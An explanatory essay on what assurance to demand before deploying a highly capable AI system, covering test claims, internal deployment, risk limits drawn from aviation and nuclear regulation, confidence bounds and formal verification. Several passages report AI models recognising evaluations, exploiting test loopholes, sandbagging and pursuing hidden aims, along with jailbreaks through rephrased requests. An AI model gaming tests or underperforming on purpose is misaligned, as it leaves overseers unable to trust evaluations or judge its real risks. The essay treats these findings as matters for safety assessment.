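# What level of assurance should be demanded before deploying a highly capable AI system

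## What has to be shown before an AI system is deployed

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated safety claim about a system is true. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries whose failures can kill people have long required it, and each has its own rules about what evidence is needed. No such settled rules exist for highly capable AI systems. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of data. They can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone who is planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the level of assurance demanded before a model is used affects people other than its buyers.

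Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, with "rarely" defined by a number. A system may therefore be safe without being assured, if nobody has good enough reasons to believe that it is safe. They write that much recent work has made AI more reliable without assuring it in this sense, because the work doesn't justify any limit on how often the improved system will fail.

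### Four claims from 10,000 clean tests

Take a developer with a new model, a release date three weeks away and a folder of test results. The testers ran the model 10,000 times and recorded no failure. Someone at the company now has to approve the release, and the sentence which that person signs could be any of these:

1. The testers saw no failure.
2. The model passed its test suite.
3. The system will not fail in use.
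4. The system cannot fail.

Each sentence commits the developer to more than the one above it and needs stronger evidence.

The claim that testers saw no failure is about past runs, and the log of those runs is almost enough to verify it. Some doubt remains because a person or a program had to decide whether each run counted as a failure. Engineers call this judge the test oracle. If the oracle misses a subtle flaw in a piece of code, the run is logged as having no failure.

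A test suite is a fixed set of tests with a pass mark. To say that the model passed, the developer must also show that the 10,000 runs were the whole suite, with no unfavourable ones removed, that the pass mark was set before the results came in, and that the testers ran the same version that customers will get. Even this doesn't establish what the suite measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, many standard tests fail to measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut.

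The claim that a system will not fail in use is a prediction, and it needs much stronger evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a valid prediction from testing requires test cases drawn at random from the real pattern of use, which engineers call the operational profile, and a test set-up that reproduces the real environment. The oracle that judges the results must also be correct, the number of tests large enough, and the future like the past. A test suite that the developer wrote to probe known dangers is not a random sample of use, however large it is. Even when the sample is perfect, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that a clean record gives only about even odds of an equally long clean record to come. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure would therefore give about even odds of no failure in the next 10,000 requests, which a service that handles a million requests a day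 gets through in under fifteen minutes.

The claim that the system cannot fail covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried, so a single failure refutes it. Establishing the claim requires a proof, however many tests the system has passed, and the proof requires an exact definition of failure first.

It is easy to assume, without noticing, that a system that passes a test suite will not fail in use, and this assumption is important for deployment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer's case for release must concern an outcome: that the system is safe enough. A claim about procedure, such as that the developer tested with the best available techniques, is not enough.

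### What counts as a failure, and when deployment begins

"Failure" has not yet been defined, and the 10,000 runs mean little until it is. Safety engineers start from the hazard, which is any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Test runs can help estimate the probability, but severity has to be assessed in some other way. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy may fail as often as one that helps to plan a poisoning, but the harm is much less severe.

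A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and how severe the harm would be, and so determines what testers look for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve AI companies' safety policies by the evaluation organisation METR, found that three threat models were the most common: a model that helps malicious people develop biological weapons, a model that automates or strengthens cyberattacks, and a model that speeds up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* derives its threat models from risk scenarios and includes severe harm that arises while the company develops or stores a model, as well as harm from its use. If the 10,000 runs consisted of ordinary customer questions, they tested none of these routes.

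The two broad sources of harm in the threat models are misuse, where people use the system for bad ends, and misalignment, where the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They require different evidence. Testers can study misuse by playing the attacker, but to study misalignment they must find out how the system behaves when it has an opportunity to act against its instructions, and perhaps when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Companies also differ in which of the two they cover, so when two companies call their systems safe, they may not mean safe from the same dangers. In METR's survey, Google DeepMind's policy included misalignment alongside several kinds of misuse, while Meta's listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

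Deployment means putting a system to use. External deployment makes it available to customers or the public. Internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper define it in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), makes it available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already performs real tasks. The release date in the example is therefore probably not when deployment begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Anthropic has already done this with Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which it used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

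Internal use also differs from public use in the model's safeguards and permissions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies build to comply with any request and often use for research. Employees may be able to change the model's standing instructions, and the model may have access to private code or permission to start training other models. Outsiders see almost none of this. So if the developer ran its 10,000 tests on the public version, with filters on and permissions limited, the results are weak evidence about the version its staff have been using for a month.

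### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assure than an aircraft part

Engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on knowing how it works, and tests add to that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that assuring an aircraft by testing alone would take about 115,000 years at the failure rates aviation demands. Engineers therefore list the hazards, write requirements that remove or limit them, turn the requirements into a specification, and build to it. Then they check that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished part meets the specification, and that anything in the part that wasn't required does no unacceptable harm.

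None of these checks carries over easily to a general-purpose model. The model has no fixed task, so there is no complete list of requirements for it. Developers write documents on how a model should behave, but training only makes the model follow them approximately. Almost nothing the model can do was specified in a requirement.

The lack of a defined task causes problems from the start, because safety standards first require developers to specify the intended use, the likely users and the boundaries of the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a narrow system. The developer of a general-purpose model must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organisations do not list misuse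 scenarios systematically. The system's boundaries are also unclear. A customer who retrains the model for a new trade and sells the result is both a user and a producer, and there is no standard way to record who is responsible for what.

A language model can also be given any text as input, whereas an altimeter measures only air pressure within a known range. Small differences in wording matter, and Bengio and colleagues report that simple rephrasings of harmful requests have got past a model's safety training. They also describe an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and behaviour in the real world. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same,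 so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen no reason to delay deployment.

Aviation engineers compensate for the limits of testing by understanding an aircraft's design, but AI developers mostly cannot do the same with their systems. A large model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of February 2026, computer scientists could not provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid specific harmful behaviours.

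The developer's evidence also goes out of date. An aircraft part keeps its design for years, while developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and change their instructions. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no customers who depend on a stable version, so changes inside the company may have no natural stopping points. Any prediction from the 10,000 runs depends on the assumption that the future will be like the past, and each change weakens that assumption.

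The remaining difficulty is that an AI system can behave differently in use than in testing, whereas a turbine blade behaves on the test stand much as it does on the wing. Attackers search for inputs that the testers missed, so a model's record under ordinary use is a poor guide to its record under attack. A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with the help of over 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies AI abilities and behaviours that undermine human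 control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. It adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. If the oracle in the example was itself a model, even the claim that the testers saw no failure depends on how far one can trust that model.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by assuring the whole system, meaning the model together with the filters, monitors and limits around it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can assure by established methods. This works best where a simple device can detect trouble. It is harder to do for a self-driving car, because a monitor that detects other vehicles may itself need AI, and detecting dangerous ideas in free text is at least as hard.

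### Five standards of evidence

A standard of evidence is the kind and strength of evidence required to accept a safety claim. Five standards are under serious discussion for AI, and they provide quite different assurances.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a form of mathematical proof in which a verifier certifies that the system satisfies a mathematical description of acceptable effects, given a mathematical model of how the system affects the world.

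A statistical bound is a value that the system's failure rate lies below, at a stated confidence level such as 95%. It comes from counting failures in a sample of runs, and it holds for use that resembles the sample.

Red-teaming measures how often a system fails when people or programs try to make it fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no failures does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

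Structured expert judgement uses a set procedure to obtain probability estimates from specialists and combine them into a single probability. One such procedure, the Delphi method, gives a panel a series of questionnaires with the aim of reaching a consensus.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The evidence can include test results, red-team reports and expert opinions.

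### How safe, how sure, and who must show it

The person who approves the release must decide how safe the system has to be and how sure they have to be that it is that safe. Public argument about AI safety often confuses these questions. The first sets a limit on risk, such as no more than one serious failure in a million uses. The second sets the required probability that the system stays within that limit. If two developers both claim one failure in a million, one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%, they are offering different levels of assurance. A developer can use the same 10,000 runs to support a modest claim with high confidence or a bold claim with low confidence, so a demand that names only the limit leaves the developer free to choose the confidence.

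In high-risk industries with mature risk management, the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce convincing evidence, lies on the developer or manufacturer, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). Buhl and colleagues build the same presumption into the safety case, which treats a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Practice in AI is looser, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it may well be with 10,000 clean runs and three weeks until release. The release is then delayed if the developer must show that the system is safe, but goes ahead on time if others must show that it is dangerous.

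## How low the risk must be, and how sure one must be

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit on risk. A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, on average. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an overall objective of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion flight hours.

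A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a large fleet flies enough hours that the failure could still happen during its service life. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Their figure implies about nine hours of flying a day per aircraft, or 100 million hours for the whole fleet. They thought the requirement reasonable because the system is probably one of many on the aircraft. If all 100 failure conditions occurred at exactly the limiting rate, the same fleet would have about ten fatal accidents on average.

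A limit on a rate means little without an estimate of how much the system will be used. A chatbot service with a million requests a day reaches a billion requests in under three years. If its developer applied the aviation figure of one in a billion to each request, the limit would still permit about one catastrophe in that time.

Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sets numerical targets for the frequency of faults, radiation doses, and the risks to employees and other people. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a proposed reactor, compares the design with the stricter level of these targets, which corresponds to broadly acceptable risk.

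Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In British practice, a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose an AI developer estimates the yearly risk from a model at 1 in 100,000, and another month of work on the filters would halve it. If the only requirement were a risk below 1 in 10,000, the developer could release the model today. Under ALARP, it must do the work or show that the cost of a month's delay is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This requires the developer to know how much risk each measure removes, which is harder to estimate for an AI system than for a reactor.

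The limit for one component also depends on the protection around it. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, the original target for its software-based protection system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure without any change in the software or the evidence for it. Later tests supported the figure with high confidence.

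### Proposed limits for AI

AI companies have so far avoided limits of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none stated the risk it would accept as a product of probability and severity. Some stated only one of the two. xAI named a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

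Most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk. A model becomes more dangerous if attackers become better organised or funded, even though its test scores stay the same.

Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the maximum risk it will accept and then derive measurable thresholds from it. A company might say that the chance of a release causing over 1,000 deaths within a year must stay below 1 in 10,000. It would then work out how dangerous the model's abilities can be, and how often attackers can get past the safeguards, without exceeding that limit. They give two reasons for an explicit limit. Without one, a company still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that decision. A published limit also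 lets outsiders see when the company later relaxes its standards.

Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that instead allow each company to judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Under a related principle in European transport regulation, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the state of the art in AI keeps moving, so the total risk can rise while every release looks acceptable next to the previous one. Limits on each model's risk can also let the total build up. If ten companies each release four models a year, and each model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 4%.

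The main objection to numerical limits, which is older than modern AI, is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to apply them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". A developer that has to show a risk below one in a million may well find a calculation that produces that number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these critics still recommend some safety practices over others, and that choosing between practices requires judging which makes accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability. They count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before deployment.

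Even aviation regulators don't quantify every risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) excludes some emergency evacuation equipment from the general probability requirement, because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. The regulator instead requires that equipment to have particular design features or be shown to be reliable. An AI regulator could do the same for dangers whose probability is hard to estimate, for example by requiring human approval before a model takes certain actions.

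Different kinds of harm are also hard to add together. Ziosi and colleagues list economic damage from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, loss of public trust and violations of rights, and find no settled method for combining them into one judgement. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should block a release when all the others are small. These problems are a good reason to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but they don't show that a limit on mass deaths is impossible.

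### The break-even rule

A limit doesn't have to be borrowed from another industry. It can also be calculated from what is at stake. Let p be the probability that deploying the system now causes a catastrophe, B the benefit of deploying now rather than later, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Count waiting as zero. Deploying then brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so the expected gain is

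(1 − p)B − pL.

This is positive when p(B + L) is smaller than B, so deployment is worth the risk only if

p < B/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 10,000, the limit is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Even a developer's risk estimate of 1% would be about 100 times that limit.

B is easy to overstate because it covers only the benefit lost through a delay. If a system produces 52 units of benefit in a year, a one-week delay loses about 1 unit. A developer who mistakenly entered the full 52 would get a limit of about 0.5%, which is about fifty times too high.

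The rule in this form also assumes that waiting removes the risk. If a risk q would remain after the wait, the formula limits only the extra risk from deploying early, and p may be as high as (B + qL)/(B + L). With q at 1%, deploying now is better if p is below about 1.01%. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if someone uses it to make the system safer. A developer who expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway can use the same reasoning to justify going ahead. That argument depends on the estimate of q, which the developer has an interest in setting high. It also compares only deploying now with deploying later, when the developer might be able to restrict the system or not deploy it at all.

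An irreversible loss makes the limit stricter, because L must then include everything people would have gained later had they been able to recover. If this makes L a hundred times larger, the limit falls to about one in a million. Irreversibility also makes expected gains a less reliable guide. Averages work well when wins and losses even out over many decisions, but here no later gains can make up for the loss. A developer who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 a hundred times has accepted about a 1% chance of that loss, whereas one who waits can still deploy next month with better evidence. This reasoning goes too far if L is treated as infinite, because the permitted risk is then zero and the rule forbids every deployment that carries any risk, including one that would prevent a worse disaster.

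The limit also changes when the loss falls on people who get no benefit. For them B is zero, so the limit is zero, and any added risk leaves them worse off. The developer receives much of the benefit, but the most it can lose is the company. If its own loss is capped at 100, its private limit is 1/101, or about 1%, while the limit that counts everyone's losses is still about 0.01%. A developer that honestly applies the rule to its own gains and losses can therefore expose others to about a hundred times the risk that the full calculation allows. One remedy is to give more weight to harm to people who neither benefit nor consent. If such harm counts ten times, the limit drops to about 1 in 100,000. The weight can't be calculated, because it depends on what people owe to those they put at risk.

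Both B and L are rough guesses for frontier AI, and Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. The rule is more useful for showing what a decision assumes. If someone approves a release at an estimated risk of 1% and accepts that the loss would be 10,000, they must believe that releasing now rather than later is worth at least 101, and others can then judge whether that is plausible.

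### Why one number is not enough

The p in the break-even rule has to include the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Suppose the developer's experts are 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million. This does not establish that the release meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, because the experts allow a 5% chance that their claim is false and have not said how high the risk would be in that case.

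Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case. Let y be the claimed upper limit on the probability of failure and x the doubt, so that the expert's confidence is 1 − x. Many different beliefs fit this description. In the most pessimistic of them, whenever the claim is true the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is y, and whenever the claim is false the system is certain to fail. The overall probability of failure is then

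(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For 95% confidence in a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the result is just over 5%. The experts' statement alone therefore cannot rule out a 5% chance of failure on the next use, but it does not imply that the system will fail once in twenty uses.

| Claimed upper limit on failure probability | Confidence in the claim | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
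| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | about 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99% | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| zero | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

When doubt about a claim is much larger than the claimed risk, the worst-case risk depends almost entirely on the doubt. At 99% confidence, making the claim a thousand times stronger makes practically no difference to the worst case. To guarantee a risk no higher than 1 in 1,000, an expert needs about 99.91% confidence in the tenfold stronger claim of 1 in 10,000. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the required confidence exceeds 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence or be believed if they did. The break-even limit of 1 in 10,001 is almost as demanding, since even a developer claiming zero risk would need more than 99.99% confidence to meet it.

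The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that a false safety claim means certain disaster, which few people believe. Bishop and colleagues, who proved it again in 2011, called it too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone. One way to lower the bound is to argue for a cap on the risk if the claim is false. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) takes a claim of one failure in a billion, held with 99% confidence, and assumes that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is wrong. The bound then falls from 1% to about 1 in 100,000, which is still ten thousand times the risk in the original claim. The cap needs its own evidence, which for an AI system might have to come from limits on what the system can reach or do.

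Uncertainty about the probability of failure raises its average estimate, even without worst-case assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled judgements that all put the most likely failure probability at 0.003. The average was 0.004 when the spread of belief was narrow and 0.01 when it was wide, because a probability can't be below zero but can be many times higher than the most likely value. An assessor who reports only the most likely value misses this increase.

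Failure-free use also lowers the bound, quickly at first. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2011 work, an expert starts out 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%), which makes the worst-case failure probability about 1%. After 50 representative demands without a failure, the worst case falls to about 0.06%, close to the expert's original claim. This kind of evidence suits a protection system that engineers can test safely. It helps much less with a catastrophe that could happen the first time the conditions for it arise, because the developer would have to risk the catastrophe to collect the evidence.

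If doubt matters this much, it makes sense to try to reduce it directly. Members of a British study group on nuclear software proposed a companion to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which confidence in a claimed safety level should be as high as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet taken up the proposal for a formal demonstration of confidence, although British nuclear guidance by then required independent checks to build confidence.

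### Probably safe and known to be safe

An 80% chance that a system is safe is different from high confidence of safety in 80% of cases. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe, but the evidence looks much the same for all of them. The evaluator can only give each model an 80% chance of being safe. If the developers release all 100, 20 unsafe models go into use. If they require 99% confidence, they release none, including the 80 safe ones.

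In the second situation, the evaluator reaches 99.9% confidence that each of 80 models is safe, and the evidence reveals that the other 20 are dangerous. The developers can release the 80, and the expected number of unsafe models among them is less than 0.1. The proportion of safe models is almost the same in both situations, but developers can tell which ones to release only in the second.

The distinction matters most for misalignment. A researcher may have good general reasons to think that a new model probably doesn't pursue hidden aims, and may be right. Those reasons can still leave a 20% doubt about every model, and more arguments of the same kind may never remove it. A test helps if its result would differ between a safe model and a dangerous one. Convincing an outside auditor is harder still, because the auditor needs evidence they can check without trusting the researcher's judgement.

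### Words or numbers

Many safety policies describe risk in words such as "very low", "low" and "acceptable". Of the companies Stelling and colleagues assessed, Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms from "low" to "very high". Others referred to "meaningful uplift", or significant help to an attacker, without defining how much help counts as meaningful.

The argument for describing risk in words is that it avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports. An expert may have good reason to think one danger less likely than another, but no good reason to choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100,000. Once such a number is in a document, people may treat it as a measurement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on confidence in an argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult. Words can also describe harms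 to rights or public trust, which have no natural unit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts estimates in either words or numbers.

The case for numbers is that people can combine them, compare them and later check whether they were right. Nobody can put "very low" into the break-even rule. If one reader takes it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000,000, both may approve a release without noticing that they disagree by a factor of a thousand. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety argument even when the estimate is doubtful, because it shows where the largest doubts are.

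The FAA's aviation guidance has both worded and numerical probability terms. In the European version, as the training company Sassofia (2024) presents it, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This wording can obscure how much risk remains. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the corresponding limit of one in a billion still leaves about a 10% chance that the failure will happen in their fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

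For AI, the better choice is probably a worded scale in which every term has a numerical range, with confidence stated separately. When there is only one rating, people tend to use it to express both how often they think a system will fail and how sure they are. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this happening with safety integrity levels, which are numbered bands of failure probability in a widely used engineering standard. Some assessors handle doubt by moving a system down one level, which allows for a failure probability ten times higher. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this could be too generous, and suggested moving down at least two levels when the argument rests on qualitative evidence that the developer followed a good process.

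## Mathematical proof

In engineering, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Only a mathematical proof can establish that a system will not fail in a stated way on any input. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, so its conclusion holds in reality only if that description is accurate.

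*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending formal verification to highly capable AI systems, an approach it calls guaranteed safe AI. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although testers had spent months on it. The paper compares AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, has funded similar research through its Safeguarded AI programme.

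### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the system's effects on the world (the world model), a mathematical description of acceptable effects (the safety specification), and a verifier that checks the system against both and produces a certificate that other people can check. Without a world model, a verifier could only prove facts about the system's outputs, and most of the harm people worry about happens after the system produces them.

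Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three parts by how rigorous they are. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 1 the model is a simulator trained on data, and nobody can inspect it. At level 3 human experts have fully audited the model. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2 an opaque AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language. At level 3 people write formal rules by hand for a few limited properties.

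The verifier has the longest scale:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly varied at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, and at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
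| 8 | Does the same, and can state how much remains uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees in the proposal. Standard test suites and automated red-teaming are at levels 2 to 4. A proof that failure is impossible would qualify for level 9, as would a proof that its probability is below 1 in 10,000. Unlike a statistical bound from testing, the proven bound would cover everything in the world model.

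A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, if a level 10 proof relies on a level 1 world model, the proof is flawless but applies only to a simulator that nobody understands.

### A proof for a power line

Suppose an AI system manages a power line that can safely carry 100 megawatts. At the start of each minute it reads a meter and decides how much demand to connect or disconnect. The engineers want to prove that the load never exceeds 100 megawatts.

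They don't need to prove anything about the AI system itself. Instead they put a short program between it and the switches. The program approves a decision only if the meter reading plus the proposed change is at most 93 megawatts. Otherwise it disconnects enough demand to bring the total down to 93. The engineers' world model consists of three assumptions:

1. The meter is never wrong by more than 2 megawatts.
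2. Demand outside the system's control rises by at most 5 megawatts in a minute.
3. The switches carry out every order fully and at once.

Let m be the meter reading and a the change that the program allows, which is negative when it disconnects demand. The true load before the change is at most m + 2. After the change it is at most m + a + 2, and by the end of the minute it is at most m + a + 2 + 5. The program guarantees that m + a is at most 93, so the load is at most

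93 + 2 + 5 = 100.

The same reasoning applies to every minute, every meter reading and every decision the AI system could propose. It holds even if the system is badly faulty or is trying to overload the line, as long as the system can't reach the switches, the meter or the short program by some other route.

Attempting a proof can also expose a mistake. If the engineers had forgotten the meter error and set the program's limit at 95, the proof would have failed, because a reading of 95 can mean a true load of 97, and a rise of 5 would then take the line to 102. Even thousands of tests with an accurate meter would not have revealed the mistake.

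The proof establishes that the line never carries more than 100 megawatts if the meter is accurate to within 2 megawatts, uncontrolled demand rises by at most 5 megawatts a minute, and the switches respond immediately. It doesn't guarantee that the line won't overload, because the meter could break, a switch could stick, or demand could jump by 8 megawatts when a heatwave begins. The 100-megawatt limit could also be too high on a hot day, when a line can safely carry less. The specification is incomplete too, because the program could satisfy it by disconnecting everyone, including a hospital.

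Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each minute that one of the three assumptions fails. The guarantee then has about a 99.86% chance of holding for a day, but only about a 59% chance of holding for a year, which has 525,600 minutes. In the other 41% of cases, the proof can't rule out that the line overloads, though most broken assumptions would probably do no harm.

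The person who approves a deployment therefore needs to know how likely the proof's assumptions are to be true. With 99.9% confidence in the world model and the specification, Bloomfield and colleagues' formula still gives a worst-case risk of 1 in 1,000, and even a perfect proof cannot reduce it.

### What AI systems had proved by late 2026

Until recently, formal verification took so much work that engineers used it mainly for small, critical programs. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

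Formal verification now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on automatically generated inputs. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could prove anything.

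EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists conditions that make the result narrower than "123 secure libraries". The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. They establish that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The test programs perform one sequence of operations at a time, and the proofs assume mathematical models of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor.

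Even so, the result covers far more inputs than testing could. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could try only a tiny fraction of them. But the proofs don't show that a library gives correct answers. A library that decodes images could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy the specification. The proofs also don't automatically apply to the same library on another kind of processor, because they concern the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs.

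Other groups have worked on these limits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented the first published machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved more demanding properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Their AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof for the unmodified code.

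In both the Signal project and traditional formal verification, a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is useful when the writer is an AI system of uncertain reliability. People still have to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the checker takes as given, and a person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications.

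### What this means for a large neural network

None of these results is about what a language model will say or do. Engineers can define a crash without knowing what a library is for, so the same specification works for all 123 libraries. There is no comparable definition of a harmful answer. A proof that a chatbot's software never crashes would still hold if the chatbot explained how to make a poison.

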